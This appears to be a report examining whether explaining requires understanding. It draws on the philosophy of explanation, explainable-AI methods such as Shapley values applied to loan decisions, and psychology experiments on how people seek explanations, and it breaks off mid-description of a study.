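# Does Explanation Require Understanding? The Aims of Human Learning and Machine Learning

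## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks, hospitals and public authorities now use such programs in decisions about people, and often no one, not even the programmers, can follow how a program reached its result. Researchers call this opacity, and they call the field that tries to reduce it explainable AI. One common view, which this report calls the argument from aims, attributes opacity to the purpose of learning. It holds that people learn in order to understand and so can explain what they have learned, whereas machine learning serves only to predict, so its decisions come without explanations.

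*Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* quotes an example from the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm. Training may enable both an engineer and an AI system to predict that a bridge will collapse, but Holm wrote that "only the engineer can explain that decision", using physical models that other people can check.

### The five steps

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human learning aims at understanding.
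2. Whoever understands something can explain it.
3. Machine learning aims at prediction.
4. Machine learning therefore yields models that come without explanations.
5. So explaining an AI decision is impossible, or needs something added to the model.

Serious thinkers defend the premises about aims. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people think with causal theories, which let them intervene in the world and run experiments that produce new data, while AI predicts from data about the past. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in an essay reported by Fortune (2023) that the human brain is built to "create explanations" rather than "infer brute correlations". The computer scientist Peter Norvig has disputed Chomsky's views on statistical models.

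The plainest statement of the link between understanding and explaining is *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post by the AI researcher Walid Saba on the blog of the magazine Communications of the ACM. Saba imagines two robots that must each evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One applies rules for addition and multiplication. The other has processed a great many worked examples and looks for a similar one. Both may answer 21, but Saba argues that only the robot with the rules can explain why and handle expressions unlike any it has processed before. Saba concludes that understanding and the ability to explain each imply the other.

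Step 4 depends on that second direction, that only those who understand can explain. Premise 2 alone implies nothing about machines, because even if whoever understands can explain, something that lacks understanding might be able to explain too. Step 4 also assumes that a process yields only what it aims at, which is doubtful in general. A person who walks to work to save the fare also gets exercise. Training for prediction might likewise produce understanding, or something that serves the same purpose, as a by-product.

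Saba adds a link from understanding to generalisation, and from this predicted that neural networks would never plan or reason at a high level. Later systems have contradicted that prediction. On Saba's own premises, their success would even count as evidence that they understand something, so each link in the argument needs a separate test.

Different steps of the argument call for different evidence. Experiments on human learners can test whether people learn by seeking explanations. The claim that whoever understands can explain is partly philosophical and partly empirical, since psychologists can check how well people explain what they know and what they decide. Learning theory helps settle what training for prediction aims at. Researchers can investigate whether the resulting models come without explanations by experimenting on the models' internal workings and testing the accounts they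 give of themselves. Cases from science and mathematics in which people had a result before they understood it bear on the human side of the contrast as much as on the machine side. The conclusion concerns what anyone can tell the person affected by a decision, and the relevant evidence comes from law and from studies of people who receive explanations.

### How training works

A predictive model is a rule, usually derived from data, that maps inputs to expected outputs. Prediction here includes more than forecasting the future. A program that labels a photograph "strawberry" predicts the label a person would give it. Suppose a bank wants to estimate which loan applicants will default. For each past borrower, it has data on income, savings, credit history and whether the loan was repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how the inputs combine.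 The formula gives a probability of default for each past borrower, and a number called the loss measures how far that probability was from what happened. A common choice of loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a borrower who defaulted, the loss is 1.61 if the model had put the chance of default at 0.2, and 0.22 if it had put it at 0.8. The training program then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes those changes. In symbols, each parameter θ becomes θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over the data until the loss stops falling appreciably.

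Training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begins in the same way, but with text instead of loan records. The models output a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Felin and Holweg estimate that the largest models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person over 164,000 years to read without pause. They estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years. Developers usually then train the models further for other goals, such as giving answers that people prefer.

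Premise 3 rests on the fact that the loss in these examples has no term for reasons. Opacity has a separate source. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that each input to a linear formula contributes to the result independently of the others. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of non-linear operations, so the effect of changing one input depends on all the rest. A reader who could see every parameter might still be unable to say how income affected the result.

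### Explanation, understanding and justification

An explanation is an answer to a why-question about an event, a fact or a decision. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), a paper on statistical modelling, reserves it for causal explanation. But the paper notes that researchers testing causal theories mostly use models of association, which are also the usual tools for prediction.

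To understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by psychologists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, traces one test of understanding to the philosopher James Woodward. The test is that a person who understands a system can answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The argument from aims mostly concerns explanatory understanding, such as understanding why a bridge will fall rather than just knowing that it will. Philosophers disagree about what else explanatory understanding requires.

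A justification gives reasons why a decision is right, whether or not those reasons caused it.

### A refused loan

A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant asks for an explanation. The request could mean any of these:

- Why did the model give this output?
- Why do borrowers in this position default?
- Why is it right to refuse?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that answers about the model and answers about the world can differ widely. They studied Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. It has two versions. The observational version uses correlations in the data to guess the inputs not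 yet revealed, so a high income, for example, also raises the expected savings. The interventional version ignores those correlations and credits only inputs that the model uses. For a linear model, the interventional credit is β(x − μ), the input's weight times its difference from the average.

In one test, the researchers used survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with the model's inputs. With real loan data, the researchers then changed each applicant's inputs to the average, one at a time, in order of the credit each input had received. The model's estimate of default risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking, so that version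 is more useful to an applicant who wants a different answer from this particular model. The observational version did better when the aim was to find causes in the world. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, its ranking recovered more of the 40.

Correlations are still an unsafe guide to causes. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) gives the example of a lender that grants a loan whenever income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Every past applicant with a safety deposit box also got a loan, so a model trained on the records might predict approval from the box alone. "The applicant has a box" would then correctly explain the model's output but not the lender's approval. Renting a box would not get anyone a loan, while savings of 45,001 would, even with no income.

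Researchers use the word "faithful" in two ways, which can hide the difference. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) calls an explanation faithful when it matches the process or model it is supposed to explain. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses the word for an explanation that matches the relationships in the data. An explanation of the deposit-box model could be faithful in Wang's sense but badly misleading about lending. Wang also warns against mistaking a plausible reason for an explanation of either kind. A system may predict people's choices correctly and give a plausible reason for each without having found anything that produced them.

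Whether the refusal is right is a further question. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a report that an applicant's age, 55, contributed 40% towards a rejection. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't establish whether a bank may count age at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for estimating the contribution of each input, and adds that a person may also want to know how to correct or appeal the outcome and who approved it. Górski compares the bank to a court, where people expect the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not a record of the neurons that fired while the judge was deciding.

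Writers disagree about how closely justification and explanation are connected. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation of the factors behind a decision as one part of its justification. The definition quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) allows a justification to leave out how the decision came about. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies justification to the use of the model on the whole population of applicants rather than to individual decisions. That cannot be enough for a refused applicant, because the bank may have applied a defensible rule to the wrong income figure, and only an account of the individual case would reveal the error.

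Both everyday speech and careful texts mix these meanings. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), an explanation for a decision generally means "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome". The paper then proposes a principle about the model, that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a given input influenced the output.

The argument from aims similarly shifts from understanding a subject, such as bridges or defaults, in its premises to explaining a model's decision in its conclusion. An engineer who understands why bridges fall can answer a question about the world. A bank could trace exactly how its formula produced a refusal without having any theory of why people default.

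### Explainer and listener

An explanation has a producer and a recipient, who may be the same person, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes. Premise 2, that whoever understands can explain, is about the producer. Complaints about opaque decisions are usually about the recipient's lack of understanding. One can understand an explanation when the other doesn't, as when a clerk reads out a letter about a refused loan without following it and the applicant understands it perfectly.

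*Explanatory Learning* (2022) holds that the recipient of an explanation has understood it when it lets them make predictions about phenomena they have never experienced. Páez likewise measures a user's understanding of a machine-learning system by their success in using it. Górski distinguishes developers, auditors, bank analysts and clients as recipients, and doubts that any single explanation could serve them all. Someone may also want to learn about the world from a model instead of about the model itself. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* asks under what conditions scientists who learn from a neural network that something is so also understand why.

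### Two programs that predict a fall

Whether a model itself could understand anything depends on what counts as understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues explore this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations and returns the entry for that time. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right. EQUATION gets 76% because its formula ignores air friction. The question is which program understands falling objects more deeply.

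On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it. EQUATION then has a better claim to understanding than the table, since it represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. An internal representation whose structure matches that of the thing it represents is often called a world model. But a system may have such a representation and fail to use it correctly. Few people would say that someone who constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain.

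On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. LOOK-UP does better if the test score is the measure, but most researchers who test AI systems also care about new cases, where EQUATION does better. For a time of 1.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 1.5², or about 11 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives nothing. This account has a difficulty too, because any set of tests is finite. Success at predicting falls in a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects in general or of something much narrower, and a high score is weaker evidence of understanding once developers have tuned a system to the test.

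In their review, Chen, Grimm and colleagues do not endorse any single account. They allow for accounts that combine the two, and for two optional requirements. The first is a history requirement, that a system's internal model or ability must have come from suitable contact with the thing understood. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to actual falling objects, including the effects of air friction. The second requirement concerns experience, as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is yet."

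The argument from aims depends heavily on how understanding is defined. If understanding is an ability, a system trained only to predict could acquire it by predicting well enough, provided that its predictions extend to new cases and to what would happen if things were different. If understanding is an internal structure, researchers have to examine what training produces inside the system. Under either definition, the aim of the training does not show whether the system understands. If understanding also requires experience, neither testing the system's predictions nor examining its internal structure could settle the question.

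Neither program can put an answer into words. EQUATION contains the formula, but a person has to read it and say what it means. LOOK-UP has the weaker claim to understanding, yet its outputs are very easy to explain. It gave that distance for two seconds because that is the entry beside two seconds in its table, though the table doesn't show why objects fall that far.

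## Philosophical arguments on whether explaining requires understanding

LOOK-UP and EQUATION suggest that understanding something and explaining it may be separate abilities. The argument from aims links them through premise 2, that whoever understands something can explain it, and step 4 depends on the converse, that whoever can explain something understands it. Philosophers have debated both claims, mostly without machines in mind.

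### Grasping an explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends the "simple view" that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. The explanation is a set of statements with a certain structure. If explanations are causal, for instance, the statements must describe a process that made a difference to the outcome. To grasp the explanation, a person has to grasp that the statements are true and how they fit together.

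Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing what it is. Someone might learn from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but not see how the derivation goes. Strevens argues that this person knows what the explanation is but does not understand why Kepler's laws hold. Strevens does not say what grasping is, and calls this perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. The simple view therefore gives no way to check whether a person, or anything else, has grasped an explanation.

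People also speak of understanding a theory. Strevens thinks they mean being able to use the theory to construct explanations, or at least to follow them. This does not require the theory to be true. Historians can understand the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion, because there is no phlogiston.

### Lipton's counterexamples

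The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in a 2009 essay, *Understanding Without Explanation*, that people can understand why something is so without having an explanation. According to Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Lipton identified understanding with the benefits that an explanation brings, which are knowledge of causes, of necessity, of possibility and of how different phenomena fit together. If a person can get one of these benefits in another way, they can understand without an explanation.

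Lipton illustrated causal understanding with the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, a planet sometimes appears to reverse its course across the sky. Someone who plays with an orrery can come to see why, but may be unable to put it into words. Lipton held that an explanation must be explicit, so this person understands the reversal without having an explanation of it.

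Lipton illustrated necessity with Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light body tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy body alone. But the pair is heavier than either body, so it should also fall faster. It cannot do both, so acceleration cannot depend on mass. The argument shows that this must be so without explaining what makes it so.

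Lipton's example for possibility is a boxing match in which the better boxer has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round, but the opponent wins in the fifth with a lucky punch. A spectator who knows only about the agreement is wrong about the cause but knows that the weaker boxer would have won anyway. Lipton's last case, on how phenomena fit together, drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Scientists who have learned from standard problems can often recognise a new problem as one of the same kind without being able to say what the problems have in common.

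Strevens replies that the person with the orrery grasps an explanation but cannot articulate it. Galileo's argument relies on intuitions about physics, such as the intuition that a rope between two bodies does not affect how they fall. A person who follows the argument has grasped part of the correct explanation if those intuitions belong to it, and otherwise has only an impression of understanding. Strevens thinks the boxing spectator also has only an impression of understanding.

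The reply about the orrery protects the simple view but counts against premise 2. Strevens and Lipton agree that the person in the orrery example understands why the planet seems to turn back but cannot tell anyone why. They disagree only about whether to call what the person has grasped an explanation.

Khalifa instead accepts that all of Lipton's cases involve some understanding, but argues that in each one a correct and reasonably good explanation would provide everything the person already understands and more. A spectator who knows about both the agreement and the punch understands the result better than one who knows only about the agreement. Someone who knows what does determine acceleration can also rule out mass. A second user of the orrery might do everything the first can and also give a running commentary.

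One might object that the commentary adds only words. Khalifa answers that if putting a cause into words adds nothing, explanations need not be verbal. A mute person who signs that a switch makes a device oscillate has explained the oscillation, so it is hard to say why someone who demonstrates the switch with improvised gestures has not explained it too.

Khalifa also points out that alternatives to explanation can fail to provide any understanding. For example, one can argue that either parity (a kind of mirror symmetry) is conserved in strong nuclear interactions or unicorns exist, that unicorns do not exist, and that parity is therefore conserved. The argument is sound, but nobody learns from it why parity is conserved. Khalifa concludes that explanation is the ideal against which to measure other kinds of understanding. This claim is weaker than the simple view, because a person can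 fall short of an ideal and still understand something.

### Modelling what depends on what

Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* further weakens the link between explanation and understanding. On this account, understanding a phenomenon means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Causal graphs, which show which parts of a system affect which others, can represent part of such a model. A person understands the phenomenon better as their model becomes more accurate and comprehensive.

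Such a model also includes which things do not depend on each other. From Earth, the sun and the moon look almost the same size, and generations of astronomers suspected a connection. The sun's diameter is about 400 times the moon's, and the sun happens to be about 400 times further away. Someone who learns that the two apparent sizes are independent has improved their model, even though they have learned that one does not explain the other. Dellsén thinks Galileo's argument works in the same way, by showing that acceleration and mass are independent.

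Some facts may have no explanation. One candidate is the value of the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. No accepted theory explains this value. Dellsén argues that if nothing explains it, physicists who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than those who were still unsure. Khalifa's ideal doesn't account for this difference, because there would be no correct explanation to know.

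Khalifa has contested a similar example from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, in which an electron goes left or right purely by chance. Kvanvig held that nothing explains why it went left. In answer, Khalifa used a criterion from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Let E be the outcome, F the alternative and B the background conditions. A further fact A helps to explain why E happened rather than F if

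P(E | A & B & (E or F)) ≠ P(E | B & (E or F)),

that is, if learning A changes the probability of E. The chance process itself could then count as part of an explanation, since a different process might have given different odds. Dellsén responds by changing the example. Suppose the electron can pass through either of two processes, each with a 50% chance of sending it left. Learning which process it went through leaves the probability at 0.5, so by Hitchcock's criterion this explains nothing about why it went left rather than right. Dellsén says that anyone who learns it still understands the event better. A critic could call it merely one more known fact about the event, and Dellsén does not claim that the cases refute the rival view.

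In another of Dellsén's cases, people come to understand something other than what is explained. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which gave electrons orbits with fixed radii, helped explain why hydrogen gives off light only at particular wavelengths. Bohr assumed the orbits without explaining them, yet scientists credit him with improving their understanding of the atom, not just of the light.

Dellsén's claims concern understanding a phenomenon, not understanding why something is so. Dellsén even rejects Lipton's view that Galileo's argument lets anyone understand why acceleration is independent of mass. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that the two kinds of understanding differ much. It is hard to imagine someone who understands the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains but not why or how the Comanche dominated them. That seems right for most events. But if a fact has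 no explanation, there is nothing to understand about why it holds, though a person can still understand how other things depend on it. Understanding why something is so probably requires grasping at least part of an explanation, while understanding a phenomenon in Dellsén's sense does not.

### Whether listeners have to understand

The philosopher Carl Hempel defined explanation without reference to the listener. On his best-known model, an explanation of an event is a deductive argument that derives the event from general laws and particular facts. For example, one might explain why a pipe burst by citing the overnight temperature and laws about how water expands as it freezes. As Strevens describes the model, the argument must be valid and use a law, and its premises must be true. These requirements do not depend on whether anyone follows the argument, so an explanation could be correct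 even if it was too complicated for any human to understand. Hempel considered a listener's feeling of understanding a psychological by-product.

Hempel connected explanation with good reasons for belief. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, examines the idea that understanding why something happened is the same as having a good reason to believe that it did. But people can have excellent reasons to believe that something happened without understanding why. If an honest, expert adviser says that a computer's hard disc is badly fragmented, the owner has good reason to believe it but no idea why it happened. Sometimes the thing we believe even explains our evidence for it. The red shift in a galaxy's light is evidence that the galaxy is receding, but the recession explains the red shift. Lipton prefers the view that most explanations work by giving information about causes.

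Other philosophers, such as Stephen Grimm and Henk de Regt, treat understanding as the goal of explanation. On de Regt's definition, quoted by Dellsén, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. "Intelligible" here means roughly that the scientists can use the theory, so whether an explanation gives understanding depends partly on their skills. More recently, in *A communication-first account of explanation*, Harding and Gerstenberg base a formal theory of causal explanation on a theory of conversation, in which people ask and answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

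If understanding is the goal of explanation, it might also serve as a test for theories of explanation. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* describes the philosopher Michael Friedman's 1974 challenge that any adequate theory of scientific explanation must show how explanations give understanding. *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)* (Skow, 2018) argues that philosophers cannot judge theories of explanation this way.

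1. The test relies on the idea that explanation is what produces understanding.
2. This could mean that knowing the answer to the question "why X?" is enough for understanding why X. Skow argues that this is false.
3. It could instead mean that explaining why X to people always makes them understand why X. But a theory of explanation is meant to say only what it takes for something to be an answer to a why-question, not what it takes to convey the answer to an audience. On this reading, the idea is useless for judging such theories.
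4. So the idea cannot serve as a test on either reading.

Step 2 is open to dispute. Philosophers often discuss a person who knows that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Many say that this person knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Hazlett finds it just as natural for the person to say, "I don't really know why the house burned down". Khalifa would say that the person understands a little, since understanding comes in degrees. If either is right, examples like this do not show that someone can know why something happened without any understanding of why.

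Step 3 is stronger, because an explanation can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its content. In *Helping others to understand*, Gaszczyk proposes that to explain well, a speaker should put the audience in a position to understand. In Gaszczyk's example, a teacher has done this even though the pupils put on headphones during the lecture and don't understand. This standard can distinguish a good teacher from a bad one without settling what counts as a correct answer to a why-question. Similarly, a letter may state correctly why a bank refused a loan but still be no use to the applicant if only a statistician could follow it.

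### Whether the explainer has to understand

People ordinarily expect those who explain something to understand it. In *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, Turri argues that this expectation is a rule of explaining, citing observations about conversation. People can request an explanation by asking "Do you understand why this fire started?" and can decline to give one by saying "Sorry, I don't understand it myself." Anyone who offered to explain the fire while admitting they didn't understand it would sound absurd. Turri also derives the rule from three premises: people should assert only what they know, explaining consists of assertions that answer questions such as why something happened, and understanding consists in knowing the answers.

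But people can break a rule about how to do something and still be doing it. Gaszczyk cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compared the rules of assertion to the rules of a game, which players can break without ceasing to play. If Turri is right, people should not explain what they do not understand, but they may still be able to. Turri also leaves open whether the rule has exceptions.

Suppose a pupil has memorised a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In the proof, one multiplies together all the primes on any finite list and adds 1. None of the primes on the list divides the result, so the list is missing at least one prime. The pupil recites this perfectly to a classmate who has asked why the primes never run out. The classmate works through an example, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, and understands. But when the classmate asks why one has to add 1, the pupil has no idea.

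A pupil can give a classmate a correct proof and be unable to answer the first question about it. Khalifa says that students who know an explanation by rote have some understanding of what it explains, but a pupil who attached no meaning to the words would not have even that. The classmate could have got the same proof from a textbook, which understands nothing. Gaszczyk discusses a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding the subject. The class can learn to understand it, but Gaszczyk holds that the teacher has arguably not performed the act of explaining, because the teacher did not intend to explain. That may be the right way to use the word, but it doesn't change what the class has learned.

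Composing an explanation is harder than passing one on. Strevens says that understanding why something happens and constructing an explanation of it "arrive as twins", as proof and knowledge do in mathematics. Whoever first proved the result about primes came to understand it by working out the proof. Answering the classmate's question also requires either some grasp of how the steps depend on one another or another memorised answer. Memorised answers run out if the classmate keeps asking freely chosen questions.

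### Teachers who do not believe what they teach

The best-known cases in this debate involve speakers who are well versed in their subject. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, discuss an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella, a creationist teacher, gives accurate lessons on evolution out of a sense of duty. Lackey calls assertions like Stella's "selfless". The pupils come to know what Stella teaches them because they believe her, but Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it, and knowledge requires belief.

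Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, adapts the case to understanding. Lilith, a science teacher who denies that people are changing the climate, prepares a seminar from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She learns how the theory's claims fit together, draws correct inferences from them and can answer questions about why sea levels are rising. On a school trip, she might tell her pupils that a glacier will be gone in about 100 years unless emissions fall sharply. The pupils believe her, and Malfatti argues that they come to understand climate change even though Lilith does not.

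Lilith lacks only belief in the theory. Malfatti describes her as understanding it and as probably able to say what would happen if things were different, so she would probably count as understanding climate change by Woodward's test. Her case is good evidence that people can explain well what they do not believe, but poor evidence that they can do so without grasping it. Malfatti's own thesis requires the speaker to understand the theory.

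Critics of Lackey's example also argue, as Malfatti reports, that even if Stella does not know that evolution occurred, the biologists she learned the theory from do. Perhaps somebody in the chain must have the knowledge before a listener can acquire it, and the same could be true of understanding. The pupil who recites the proof and the textbook that prints it both depend on a mathematician who worked it out. On this view, someone who lacks understanding can pass on an explanation but cannot be the source of one.

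Some philosophers deny that speakers can pass on understanding. In *On Understanding and Testimony*, Malfatti quotes Linda Zagzebski's view that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student comes to understand. Alison Hills's reason is that understanding why something is so means having a set of abilities, such as explaining it, explaining similar cases and drawing the right conclusion from the reason it is so, and abilities take practice. Malfatti compares gaining understanding to learning to score a penalty, which nobody manages by listening to advice on the bench.

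One reply to this view that Hazlett considers is that understanding is sometimes easy. A person who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it understands at once what happened. Gaszczyk takes a similar example from Grimm, in which someone late for work just says "Traffic" and the listener understands why. *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* argues that teaching can in principle transmit understanding, although good teachers also show students how to produce knowledge for themselves.

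If Zagzebski and Hills are right, listeners have to reach understanding through their own effort. The explainer's understanding then matters less to them, because what they need is good material, which a book can sometimes provide. It matters more when a listener gets stuck, because someone then has to identify the difficulty and try another approach.

### Whether understanding requires truth

Philosophers call understanding factive if nobody can understand something through falsehoods. Strevens defends a version of this view with the example of creationists who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow their own account perfectly and feel that it makes sense of the canyon, but they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the account is wrong.

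This view is difficult to reconcile with science, because many of the best scientific explanations contain statements that are literally false. The ideal gas model treats gas molecules as spheres that take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but people who use the model learn how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. Malfatti and Gaszczyk both discuss the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who concludes that understanding is not factive. Gaszczyk adds the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which describes a force that physicists no longer believe in. Few people would say that Newton had no understanding of gravity.

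Strevens answers that such models should not be read literally. When physicists use the ideal gas model to explain Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, they set the long-range forces between molecules to zero. Strevens reads this as the true claim that those forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. An economic model that assumes perfectly rational people is correct only if people's irrationality makes no difference to what the model explains, which is often far from obvious.

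This works well for experts, who know which parts of a model to discount, but children are a harder case. Gaszczyk describes a primary school teacher, Bill, who tells a class that humans descended from apes. Bill knows that, according to the theory of evolution, humans and the great apes share a common ancestor, but judges that the pupils will follow the simpler version. They take Bill literally, so they believe something false. Gaszczyk argues that they still gain some real understanding of evolution, and that Bill has explained it properly.

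Those who reject factivity must explain why the creationist's story does not also count. Gaszczyk draws on de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, who require a theory to be effective, meaning that it leads to correct predictions, practical applications and better science. Malfatti suggests instead that a person's beliefs must form a stable whole and fit suitably with what experts think. Gaszczyk also considers the claim that humans descended from frogs, which is false too but gives pupils a far worse idea of which animals are closely related to humans.

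The comparison between "apes" and "frogs" suggests a way to narrow the dispute. "Apes" is the better answer because more of what it leads pupils to believe is true. A moderate defender of factivity can therefore say that Bill's pupils understand evolution to the extent that their beliefs about it are true. Khalifa requires only that explanations be approximately true, and Dellsén allows a model's comprehensiveness to make up for lost accuracy. All of these philosophers can agree that a fluent account that gets the dependences badly wrong gives no understanding of its subject, even if the audience finds it satisfying.

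### What remains of premise 2

Premise 2 is false if it means that people who understand something can put an explanation of it into words. The person with the orrery understands the planet's motion but cannot explain it, and experts are often poor teachers. Strevens adds that people may understand the tides without being able to put together an explanation of them from the physics of gravity. On Hills's account, the premise would be true by definition, because being able to explain is part of understanding. But then the person with the orrery would not fully understand the planet's motion, which few people would accept. A weaker claim still holds, which is that anyone who understands why something is so has grasped at least part of an explanation of it, whether or not they can express it.

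The converse, that only those who understand can explain, is false when explaining means passing on an existing explanation, as the pupil and the textbook show. It is much more plausible when explaining means composing new explanations and answering unexpected questions. But if understanding is an ability, doing these things reliably would be good reason to say that a system understands. If understanding is instead a special mental state, as Strevens's talk of grasping suggests, it is an open question whether a system without that state could do them. Either way, we would have to test what a system can do before concluding that it cannot explain.

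## Experiments on whether people learn by seeking explanations

Premise 1 of the argument from aims is that human learning aims at understanding. Psychologists have studied two questions relevant to this premise: whether people look for explanations unprompted, and whether doing so changes what they learn.

### A drive to explain

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that people have a mental system for working out what causes what, which operates most clearly in children and scientists. In her account, people have a drive to interpret new evidence in the light of their theories and to change the theories when the evidence requires it. Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* describes the two feelings that come with this drive as a "hmm" of curiosity that starts the search for an explanation and an agreeable "aha" when someone finds one.

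Gopnik compares the second feeling to orgasm. Lombrozo explains the comparison in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*. People can have sex only for pleasure, and they may still reproduce. Similarly, people can look for explanations because finding one is satisfying, and in the process form theories that help them predict and influence events. But Lombrozo cites J. D. Trout's argument that a sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, and people also tend to overestimate how much they understand.

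This proposal separates two senses of "aim": what a learner wants, and why the learner came to want it. A child who asks why the moon seems to follow the car wants an explanation, but children may have come to want explanations because explanations improve prediction and control. Lombrozo defends a view of this kind, and quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 called the power to explain "a kind of distance-receptor in time". People judging an explanation cannot check how useful it will be later, so they rely on signs such as simplicity and breadth. That would account for why explanations feel valuable in themselves.

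If Lombrozo is right, people seek understanding partly to predict better, and human and machine aims differ less sharply than the argument from aims requires. A defender of the argument can reply that a learner who enjoys explanations will acquire them while learning to predict better, whereas a program that only reduces its prediction error may not. Experiments show that explaining has useful effects, but Lombrozo acknowledges that, on many accounts, calling these effects the function of explaining would also require showing that natural selection or learning produced it.

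### Children who ask why

In their review *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood*, Liquin and Lombrozo define explanation-seeking curiosity as an emotional drive to learn how or why something is so. Children begin asking questions before the age of two, and the share of their questions that seek explanations peaks at around three. They are more likely to repeat a question when an adult's answer explains nothing than when it gives a real explanation. This is good evidence that they want an explanation and are not just making conversation.

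Children seek explanations selectively, and surprise can prompt them to look for one. Infants prefer to explore objects that have violated their expectations, perhaps to find out what went wrong. Other people can also prompt the search. Preschoolers spend longer exploring a new toy if they have seen an adult look surprised while playing with it, and children discover more of a toy's functions after an adult asks a question meant to teach them about it. Children also seek explanations when they expect to be able to use the information. In one study, when children had controlled the outcome, they were more curious about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

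Much of this evidence comes from studies of curiosity in general, and children are also curious about things that explain nothing, such as the names of objects. Liquin and Lombrozo say it is unclear how the desire for explanations differs from other forms of curiosity. Most experiments also measure exploration and assume that curiosity caused it. In one study they cite, 4- and 5-year-olds were more likely to try an unknown reward when the information would help with later choices, but they may have wanted either to understand or just to get more rewards.

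Asking a child to explain can bring out knowledge that asking for a prediction does not. In a study that Lombrozo describes, preschoolers heard about a character choosing between two foods, such as milkshakes, one of which was contaminated with something like a leaf. The children predicted which food the character would choose, and also explained choices the character had made. They took the contamination into account more often when explaining, sometimes mentioning germs or "yucky stuff" that had not affected their predictions. This may be partly because a child who has to explain a choice already knows what the choice was.

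### Explaining why a robot is a glorp

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested whether explaining changes what adults learn from the same examples. They invented two categories of alien robot, "glorps" and "drents", and drew four of each. The robots differed in colour, body shape and foot shape, but colour didn't distinguish the categories. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so a rule based on bodies correctly classified 75% of the robots. A rule based on feet worked for all of them but was harder to spot, because every robot had a different foot shape. The glorps' feet were all pointed at the bottom and the drents' were all flat.

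In the first experiment, 150 people studied the robots one at a time for 50 seconds each, with the category shown. Half typed an explanation of why the robot might be a glorp or a drent, while the other half typed a description of it. Everyone also had a sheet showing all eight robots. The researchers then took the sheet away, asked the participants to classify new robots, tested their memory of the old ones, and asked how the categories differed.

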